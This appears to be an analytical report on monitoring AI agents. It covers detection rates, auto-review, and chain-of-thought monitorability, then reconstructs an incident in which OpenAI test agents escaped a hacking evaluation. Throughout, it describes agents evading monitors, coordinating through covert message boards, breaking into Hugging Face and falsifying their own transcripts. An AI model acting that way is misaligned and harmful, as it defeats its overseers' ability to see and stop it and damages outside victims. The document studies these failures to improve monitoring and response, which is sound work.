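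The lack of top-level alerts is hard to interpret for the same reason. If two such runs had occurred and the monitor detected only half of them on average, it would have had a one-in-four chance of missing both.

The monitor also can't catch anything in runs that never reach it. In March, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored, mainly from custom or local set-ups. That summer, Rein and Kaufman spent three weeks testing the system for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). They could read OpenAI's internal code and the monitor's prompts, and they interviewed about a dozen OpenAI researchers and engineers. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that METR estimated 99.2% of internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring. For agents that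 called strong models through OpenAI's general programming interface, the estimate was only 75 to 94%, with substantial uncertainty. The testers also found ways for an agent to evade the monitor, and OpenAI says it has since fixed them.

According to the figures for Codex, 0.8% of its traffic is unmonitored. That is at least eight times the share OpenAI gave in March, although the two figures may not cover the same traffic. The gap for other agents matters more. If a reviewing model catches 90% of the bad runs it reads but reads only 75% of all runs, it catches about 68% of the bad ones. The true figure could be lower, because agents may be most likely to do something unexpected in unusual set-ups.

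### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when bad runs are rare. If *p* is the share of runs that are bad, *r* the share of bad runs the monitor catches and *f* the share of harmless runs it wrongly flags, then

share of alerts that are real = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

OpenAI has not been able to measure *r*, so this example uses assumed figures. Suppose a company has 10 million runs, of which 100 are bad, and its monitor catches 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The monitor raises 90 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are real. At 15 minutes per alert, staff would need about 2,500 hours to read them all. For half of the alerts to be real, the company would have to cut false alerts to about nine per million harmless runs.

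Severity levels and a second review can achieve much the same result without a near-perfect monitor. Suppose the model rates 80% of true alerts as moderate or higher, but only 5% of false ones. A second model then examines those cases more carefully and, of those, confirms 90% of the true alerts and dismisses 98% of the false ones.

| Stage (all figures assumed) | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
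|---|---|---|---|
| First review of 10 million runs | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Rated moderate or higher | 72 | 500 | 13% |
| Confirmed by a second review | 65 | 10 | 87% |

Staff now read 75 alerts, which takes about 19 hours, but these cover only 65 of the 100 bad runs. The monitor never flagged 10, the second review dismissed 7, and the other 18 were rated low, along with some 9,500 false alerts. A company can check the ratings by having people read a random tenth of the low-rated alerts. This would take about 240 hours and find roughly two of the 18, enough to suggest that some bad runs are being rated low.

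The table also assumes that the second model's mistakes are independent of the first's. A harmless run that looks suspicious to one model may well look suspicious to another, especially if the two had similar training. If the second review dismissed only half of the false alerts, 250 would remain and 21% of the final alerts would be real.

Similar models could also miss the same bad runs. A reviewing model that shares the agent's goals might even detect a bad run and not report it. OpenAI reduces this risk by reviewing runs several times with different models, including older ones, but older models may be too weak for the job. METR gave agents a hidden second task alongside their assigned one and asked another model to spot it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) shows that detection depended on how strong the reviewing model was compared with the agent. This gives OpenAI a reason to use its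 strongest model as the monitor, but it has no stronger model to monitor its strongest agents.

### What the agents do

Most of the behaviour OpenAI found came from agents trying too hard to finish a task. In one run, an agent received the error "Access is denied" and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and built a payload, the code it was trying to deliver, in small steps so that no single step looked wrong. It eventually switched to a permitted method. The wording of OpenAI's instructions had encouraged this behaviour. The company changed the wording, which made similar cases less common but did not eliminate them.

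The group that used Claude Code for espionage also split its work into harmless-looking steps, but OpenAI found no evidence that its own agents had motives beyond the task, such as self-preservation. An agent can still leak a password or damage a safeguard without such a motive.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR took 24 from public documents, mostly Anthropic's reports on its own models, and 18 from its own tests. Companies shared the other two anonymously. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Twenty-five cases involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection.

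No agent in the 44 incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR therefore concludes that "routine monitoring measures could catch all of them if applied". This is a good argument for applying such measures, since many companies run agents without any. It is much weaker evidence that monitoring catches everything, because an incident that left no trace could not have entered the collection. METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or notice.

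METR began the collection for a study of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that these agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust. The companies gave METR access to internal models and their raw chains of thought, but could redact private information or withdraw without public notice, so the evidence depends partly on what they agreed to share. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days in July 2026, four months after the study period.

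Other evidence comes from ordinary users. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched more than 183,000 transcripts posted on the social network X, many as screenshots. They found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 that involved scheming or related behaviour, such as ignoring a direct instruction or lying to a user. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold, so growing interest probably does not explain the whole increase. The study can't show how common such behaviour is, because it counts only what users noticed and chose to post, and the number of people using agents was also changing.

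### Reviewing before the agent acts

OpenAI's monitor reads a run after it has ended. If an agent leaks a password in the first minute of a three-hour run, the alert may arrive three and a half hours later. Staff can then replace the password, but they can't undo anything an attacker has already done with it. OpenAI acknowledges that a shorter delay would make the monitor more useful for security and could eventually allow it to check actions before they happen.

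In April 2026 OpenAI released auto-review, a separate Codex feature that does this for some actions. Codex normally works in a sandbox, which limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the network. It used to ask the user for permission to go beyond those limits. With auto-review switched on, a second agent decides instead of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

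Frequent approval requests also lead people to look for ways to avoid them. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's users had approved in advance all commands beginning with `python`. Since a Python script can do almost anything, that exception removes most of the protection.

The reviewing agent denied 90.3% of artificial test cases in which Codex went too far on its own initiative, for example by weakening security or destroying data. It denied 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload files. That rate fell to 90.2% when the researchers included attacks that deleted or altered data, although they considered most of the additional misses too minor to block. Human and automated testers also found ways to mislead the reviewing agent into approving commands.

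Some of the denied actions are not dangerous. The reviewing agent approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, so it denied about nine in every thousand. At that rate, it would deny six or seven of the 720 requests even if users would have accepted them all. Some of those users may have approved too readily, but the figures are compatible with most denials being false alarms. These cause less trouble than false alarms after a run, because the agent can often find another method and nobody has to investigate.

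| | Review after the run | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewing model reads | The full record, including chain of thought | A shortened record and the proposed action, without hidden reasoning |
| Actions covered | All actions in the run | Only those that need approval, 7.2% in OpenAI's example |
| Delay | Up to 30 minutes after the run ends | The agent waits for each decision |
| Cost of a false alarm | Staff time | Usually a detour by the agent |

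Reviewing every action in advance would take a lot of computation because the model would have to reread the growing record each time. If a run has 50 actions that each add one page, the model would read 1,275 pages, compared with 50 for a single review at the end. Reviewing only 7.2% of the actions would mean reading about 92 pages, or fewer with shortened records. If each review takes five seconds, the agent would wait 18 seconds in total instead of more than four minutes.

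The saving depends on where the operator sets the sandbox's limits, because auto-review doesn't check actions inside them. An agent could add a backdoor to a file it has permission to edit, the kind of attack that *AgentSpy* also missed. A review of the complete run could still find the backdoor before anyone uses the code.

An agent could also keep rewording a request until the reviewing agent accepts it. Codex therefore stops after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of approval, an agent would have a 27% chance of at least one approval in three attempts. An agent that mixed its attempts with harmless requests could avoid the first limit and make ten attempts, raising that chance to 65%. Real chances should be lower, since the reviewing agent can see some of the earlier conversation.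 Operators could also send any run with several denials to a person, even if Codex finished the task normally.

Some operators monitor runs as they happen. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, paused its riskiest tests of hacking ability in 2026 after agents acted against real people outside the test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access among the changes the institute made before resuming. For irreversible actions, limits and advance review are safer than alerts that arrive afterwards. Review of the whole run is better suited to harm that builds up over many permitted steps.

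### How far to rely on the chain of thought

OpenAI's monitor reads the agent's reasoning because tool calls often don't reveal their purpose. An agent that deletes a log to free disk space runs the same command as one that deletes it to hide a mistake, but their written reasoning may differ. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by a large group of AI researchers, argues that models that "think" in human language give monitors a chance to find the intent to misbehave. The paper recommends monitoring this reasoning alongside other safeguards. It also warns that the ability to do so may be fragile and urges developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

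AISI has since found signs of the decline that the paper warned about. It uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended (defined in full in AISI's *Technical primer*, 2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

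One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down. AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The previous best result was on problems that would take such a student about six minutes. The test covered only mathematics, but a model that can do more work without writing could also plan more of a data theft without leaving evidence.

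Models have also become better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models do it without being told to. Models may also behave differently if they suspect someone is watching. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor.

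A model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor even if the model hides nothing. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that others rely on) against real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A reviewing model that accepted the written explanation could mistake such an attack for an honest error. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) also reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

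AISI also found problems with monitors that ignore the reasoning and look only at actions. In its least protected simulated sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI tested a version of the model without its usual safeguards, so the result doesn't predict how often the released model would escape, but it shows that monitoring actions alone has become less reliable.

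OpenAI reported that monitors could learn much less from GPT-6 Astra's reasoning than from that of earlier models, but there is also evidence that reading the reasoning still works. OpenAI also reported that its agents had tried to alter records of their own runs and weaken the monitoring of internal jobs. The agents' reasoning remained readable in those cases, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it. If the attempts to alter records and weaken monitoring removed evidence, they go beyond anything in METR's collection of 44 incidents.

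AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for behaviour that is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. Reviewers can therefore treat an admission in the reasoning as strong evidence of misbehaviour, but innocent-looking reasoning only weakly suggests that nothing is wrong.

An operator can measure how much its monitor depends on the agent's reasoning by planting the same attacks twice and removing the chain of thought from one set of records. If the monitor catches 90% of the attacks with the reasoning and 50% without it, the operator has little protection against an agent that plans silently. The operator would then need stricter sandbox limits, better operating system and network records, and perhaps activation monitors.

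## What monitoring caught and missed when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, agents running on those models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. The monitor that checks the work of OpenAI's coding agents did not cover these runs. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, and METR published an independent investigation carried out with Redwood Research. Hugging Face gave its own account of the attack.

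In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must write a working attack that uses the flaw. The agent proves that the attack works by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. According to METR, about 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its usual safeguards switched off.

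OpenAI had blocked the agents' direct access to the internet but let them install software packages from an internal server running Artifactory, a product of the company JFrog. Nearly all the early warnings involved this server.

### Ten weeks of signals

On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach. It left a note on the package server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents began finding such notes and writing their own. The notes grew into a message board for agents that were supposed to work separately. The agents wrote to it with the credentials OpenAI had given them for installing packages, so there was no break-in for a security tool to detect.

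On 26 May, agents exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Agents in an unrelated experiment, which were allowed web access, found Hugging Face users' access tokens on public pages and used them to write files to Hugging Face. OpenAI's web cache logged the first of these writes 46 days before the July break-in. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI describes no response.

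On 26 June, agents took administrator control of the package server. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to find out which services are running. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that the agents were also using the package server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

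Late on 4 July, the agents used the server so heavily that it became unavailable, and another alert followed on 5 July. This time responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had administrator control. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws they knew about and built a replacement. Evaluations of hacking ability resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the new server, and 16 hours later they had a new message board, with messages written as folder names.

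| Date | Signal | Response | Days before the 19 July alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | First note between agents | None recorded | 68 |
| About 26 May | A team sees the message board and forbidden internet access | None described | 54 |
| 27 June | Port-sweep alert | Staff let the evaluation continue | 22 |
| 5 July | Alert after the package server fails | Staff rebuild the server and resume evaluations | 14 |
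| 19 July | Alert about unusual use of internal accounts | Staff stop the evaluation | 0 |

Someone at OpenAI saw the behaviour about two weeks into the 68 days, so most of the delay, 54 days, came after detection. The early notes came from training runs, so they were signs of a developing habit rather than the start of the July attack.

The 22-day delay is the clearest failure, because the June alert came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face and concerned the same evaluation, package server and kind of message board. If OpenAI had stopped ExploitGym on 27 June and kept it off until it understood how the agents were cooperating, these runs could not have attacked Hugging Face.

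### No alert for the attack itself

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, agents extracted credentials from one of Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon they were running commands on it. Over the next two days they gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's infrastructure and copied private code and data.

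OpenAI's timeline lists no alert between the restart on 7 July and 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems triggered one. The company says this intrusion did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's security tools therefore never detected that attack directly. Staff discovered it because agents were still misusing the package server six days after the attack ended. Some of these agents ran on a different model and regained administrator access with keys and code that earlier agents had left behind.

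OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The timeline lists no attempt to switch the tool off, but these credentials might have helped the agents do so.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unknown AI system had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, and its investigators had found the address of OpenAI's package server in their own evidence. Comparing the two sets of records showed that the incidents were connected, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

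### Why the signals did not stop the runs

One reason monitoring fell short was that OpenAI had concentrated its chain-of-thought monitoring on internal coding, not on research work such as training and evaluation. The high coverage of Codex therefore gave no protection here. The agents' reasoning would have been easy to interpret. For example, METR quotes one agent's reaction to finding other agents: "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

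A monitor might have caught this without the agents' reasoning. METR examined the part of the package server that held the main message board and found about 20 million files and folders, of which 1.2 million were pieces of messages or shared files. After a first look at the rest, the investigators thought fewer than 5% came from ordinary use of the server. Comparing the number of new folders with a baseline would probably have revealed that something was wrong.

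Attribution was also difficult because many research runs shared one credential for the package server. A log entry could show that a folder had been created under that credential but not which agent had created it, so METR had to match messages with agents' transcripts afterwards. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. A separate credential for each run and a trace identifier on each request would have made most of this work unnecessary. A baseline of the sandbox's normal outbound traffic would not have helped much, since the agents' traffic went to a server they were allowed to use.

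The last cause was a failure to escalate findings to the people who could act on them. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of it and of the significance of the agents' communication when staff rebuilt the compromised server in early July. The agents that had compromised the server resumed work two days after the repair.

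The June alert may have seemed less serious because ExploitGym is a hacking test, so a port sweep could look like part of the task. OpenAI gives no reason for the on-call staff's advice. Alerts for a test like this need to distinguish attacks on the assigned target from attacks on anything else.

### Would the newer monitor have caught it?

OpenAI says the monitoring system it has since deployed would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That timing is plausible because the agents reached the internet about 76 hours before they obtained Hugging Face's secrets, so the monitor would have had roughly 52 hours to raise an alert at least a day ahead. During those 52 hours, the agents rebuilt their message board and attacked several outside systems.

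The number of agents would also have made detection more likely. METR found that more than 50 joined the main board within a few hours of its first message. If a monitor had an independent 10% chance of flagging each of 50 runs, it would have a 99.5% chance of flagging at least one. The real chance could be lower because the agents mostly ran on the same model, so a monitor that missed one might miss the others for the same reason.

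However, OpenAI revised the monitor after the incident, when it already knew what to look for. The company acknowledges that hindsight improved its retrospective reviews of the agents' reasoning, though it does not say the same about the live monitor. Either way, success on a known incident is weak evidence that the monitor would catch new ones. A fairer test would use a version of the monitor from before July, or forms of misbehaviour its developers had not seen.

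OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate for the claim. A monitor that paged staff about every hacking attempt would have caught the July attack, but it would be useless for an evaluation in which every agent is supposed to hack.

Even a correct page to on-call staff could have come too late for other victims. Agents broke into a customer's application on the cloud service Modal at 08:30 UTC on 9 July, 44 hours before Hugging Face lost its first secrets. A page 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach would have come after that break-in. On-call staff would also have had to respond differently than they did in June, when they received a valid alert and let the run continue.

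OpenAI tested two of its other safeguards on the same problem. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. With Codex's normal harness and standing instructions, models attacked out-of-scope infrastructure less than 1% as often as in the ExploitGym set-up. OpenAI had left these safeguards out to measure the models' full abilities. Tests like this arguably need the closest monitoring because they have fewer other safeguards.

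### What Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face couldn't read the agents' reasoning and had to rely on its own security telemetry. It used a reviewing model to separate real alerts from routine noise. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it detected the intrusion by correlating several signals. Each of the agents' early probes was too weak to trigger escalation on its own, as explained in a SANS summary by a co-author of a post-mortem for security managers.

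Correlation helps because unrelated harmless alerts rarely appear on the same machine at once. Suppose a company has 5,000 machines, and each of three weak alerts appears on 1% of them every day. Staff would face 150 alerts a day, nearly all harmless. If the alerts are unrelated, all three would appear on the same machine once every 200 days on average (5,000 × 0.01³ = 0.005 machines a day). A machine with all three therefore deserves immediate attention. The real false alarm rate would be higher, because a routine software update could trigger all three alerts at once.

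Hugging Face's system appears to have correlated the signals without alerting the on-call team, though accounts differ. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, says that correlation was missing during the attack and that alerts were rated less severe than they should have been. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* says that the system did correlate the signals but failed to alert the on-call team. In both accounts the severity or routing of the alert was at fault, which fits the fix that Hugging Face announced. A serious signal now pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

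The day of the week mattered because most of the attack took place over a weekend. noze gives these counts from Hugging Face's reconstruction, which includes some preparation outside the company's own systems:

| Day | Actions recovered |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 |

The agents took about two-thirds of their actions on the Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday, about 58 hours after they first obtained its secrets. OpenAI's alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also came on weekends, but its staff investigated them, so a lack of weekend cover does not explain OpenAI's failure.

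Hugging Face stopped the attack six days before OpenAI's alert of 19 July. OpenAI had far better evidence, including the agents' written reasoning and their messages to each other, but nobody was reviewing it as it arrived.

Most of the agents' actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that every destructive cloud command the agents sent was a dry run, which simulates a change without making it. A log of only successful changes would have omitted most of the attack, including much of the reconnaissance that might have given an early warning.

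### Reconstructing the attack with models

After cutting off OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face gave a log of more than 17,000 events to analysis agents, which rebuilt the timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. Its later technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), describes the sequence in detail, and noze puts the final count at about 17,600 actions.

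The first models the investigators tried, which noze identifies as Claude Opus and Fable, refused to help. The work required sending real attack commands to commercial services, and their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the evidence to another company. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it.

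METR's investigators had the same problem. Safeguards against hacking initially interfered with their use of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had to give them access without those safeguards. Most victims of an attack could not count on a developer to give them such access quickly.

The agents had compressed and scrambled much of their traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze. Investigators found the rest after they worked out the key. An automated search for passwords in outgoing traffic would probably have missed most of the secrets for the same reason.

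The agents had also scattered code from their tests around Hugging Face's systems, and investigators could not tell it apart from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. SANS reports that Hugging Face therefore rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. When investigators can't trust what they find on a machine, replacing it can be quicker and safer than explaining every file.

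METR had even more material to examine. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators obtained about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models over six days, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the evidence.

To check coverage, METR took 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had created each one. It estimated that the agents in its collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board, but gaps within individual transcripts reduced the share it could read to a little over 90%. Companies could check their own telemetry the same way, by sampling known events from one source and counting how many they can find in another.

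METR was less confident about the analysis. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively by submitting a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation, so METR could not rule out that it had deliberately described the agents' behavior too favorably. Hugging Face used an unrelated model, GLM-5.2, which reduced this risk but could still make ordinary mistakes.

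### Agents that falsified their own records

The agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking the assigned programs, but they believed a reviewing model would read their transcripts, check how they had obtained each flag, and fail them for cheating. They spent days trying to defeat this check, although according to METR, OpenAI's version of the test did not include it.

METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find other ExploitGym records and learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI says they were looking for answers to the tests. In both accounts, many agents were trying to get around impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

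At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". The agent had replaced part of the software that carries out tool calls, so a different command ran. METR found only small and obvious tests of this technique, but it could not rule out subtler cases, and its automated search missed at least one known example.

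OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. But the falsified results entered the transcript as if they were genuine. These two findings conflict unless OpenAI means that the agents did not edit the stored logs, which could be intact and still contain a false record of what ran.

This weakness is harder to fix than the incomplete harness records that Dai and colleagues found. Comparing the harness's record with its traffic to the model would not expose the deception, because the false result would appear in both. A recorder in the operating system could show which command actually ran, but it would have to be outside the machine the agent controlled, because some of these agents had gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox.

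The agents had to prepare the falsification with ordinary tool calls, which remained in the transcript, so a reviewing model could flag the preparation and treat everything after it as unreliable. The agents also didn't try to hide their intentions in their chain of thought, although a future model might.

### The wiki that outsiders found

In late August two researchers, Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety group Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, searched the web for signs of unauthorised agents. They found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers that anyone can edit, Reuters reported in September. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) puts the total at 18,000 messages under 3,700 names. The agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI's, shared test answers and discussed ways around their sandbox restrictions.

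Willison dates the first posts to 24 May, two days before agents broke through OpenAI's package server to the internet. A volunteer moderator noticed them on 2 June and removed them as spam. Activity surged on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the following week. The moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so the agents made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". The posts stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst on 1 and 2 July. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down in June, but OpenAI's report on Hugging Face does not mention it.

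The moderator was therefore among the first people to see the agents' behaviour, within about ten days of its start, but had no obvious way to know that it came from a test at an AI company. Von Arx and Byrd recognised it three months after it began. Once they published their data, others could search for the same patterns. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, gave the data to an agent and began sharing further sites within hours.

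Outsiders can search only public pages, so they can't tell how many agents used private channels. OpenAI was in a much better position to look. If the agents' connections passed through its web cache or package server, its logs could have contained the wiki's address from the first day.

### What OpenAI knew, and when

Reuters quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. That doesn't fully explain the omission, because OpenAI's report describes the agents' writes to Hugging Face in May, although OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting them with the July attack. Those writes did at least involve the same company, whereas the wiki belonged to someone else.

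Techzine's *OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a secret message board* relays a claim by Reuters' sources that OpenAI had known about the wiki incident for weeks without making it public. In CPO Magazine's *Security Researchers Say OpenAI Agents Took Over a German Message Board*, the researchers say that OpenAI employees repeatedly visited the site after the posts began.

| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | Source |
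|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | One team had seen the message board and forbidden internet access | OpenAI |
| After the wiki posts began | Employees had visited the wiki | Researchers, in CPO Magazine |
| 27 June | Responders knew that ExploitGym agents were using the package server to communicate and reach other systems | OpenAI |
| 5 July | Responders knew that the server had an administrator-level compromise | OpenAI |
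| 20 July | Staff had evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| Weeks before the September report | OpenAI knew about the wiki | Reuters' sources, in Techzine |

The published evidence indicates that more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, some OpenAI staff knew that agents were communicating and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI had learned of the attack by 17 July from Hugging Face's announcement, but none of the evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI knew before 20 July that its own agents were involved.

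It is less certain what OpenAI knew about the wiki. Visits by employees would show that someone had opened the pages, but not what they understood or whom they told. METR's investigation can't settle the matter, because OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own response. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says the report notes every redaction important to its conclusions.

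### New rules for monitoring and stopping runs

By August OpenAI had extended chain-of-thought monitoring to training and evaluations of its frontier models. It aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. Monitoring is also one of the conditions for restarting the models and tests that OpenAI had shut down. OpenAI has removed the package server from this research environment and is adding sensors to the machines that run agents.

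It is also adding decoys, which SANS recommends. A decoy might be a password stored where no legitimate task would need it. Anyone who uses it is almost certainly doing something wrong, so an alert is meaningful even in an evaluation that permits hacking. An agent that recognised a decoy could avoid it, but SANS notes that agents have difficulty telling decoys from real credentials.

The new response rules address the failure in June more directly. The monitor should notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity appears, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't prove the alert false within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on software that would stop an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

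This rule would have required a pause by about 12:33 on 19 July, half an hour after the alert and more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. It might also have changed the outcome on 27 June, because staff would have had to justify continuing the run rather than stopping it.

The responders in June confirmed that the port sweep had happened and judged that the run could continue. The same mistake could happen again if staff may count an alert as false because hacking is normal in a hacking test. OpenAI is developing a list of behaviours that require escalation, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between runs, both of which occurred in June.

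The rule also makes false alarms more disruptive. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents in July. If 30,000 harmless runs each had a one-in-1,000 chance of triggering a page, staff would receive about 30 pages and could spend up to 15 hours investigating them. Researchers might then press for a less sensitive monitor. OpenAI could reduce this pressure by making it possible to pause one run without stopping the whole experiment, although pausing one run may not be enough when hundreds of agents are working together.

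OpenAI's plan also clarifies who decides when to pause a run, isolate a system or notify affected parties "where appropriate", but it sets no deadline for notifying them or the public. A deadline would matter most to people like the wiki's moderator, who cleaned up the agents' posts three months before researchers publicly identified their source.

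## Logging as a legal duty: the EU AI Act

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI decided for itself how to monitor its agents and when to tell others. The European Union's AI Act will make logging, monitoring and incident reporting compulsory for "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses that count as high-risk, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

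The Act divides the duties between the provider, which puts a system on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If a software company sells an agent that screens job applicants and a retailer uses it to hire staff, the software company is the provider and the retailer is the deployer.

### What providers and deployers must do

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must include events relevant to three purposes:

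- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a "substantial modification"
- helping the provider to monitor the system after sale
- helping the deployer to monitor its operation

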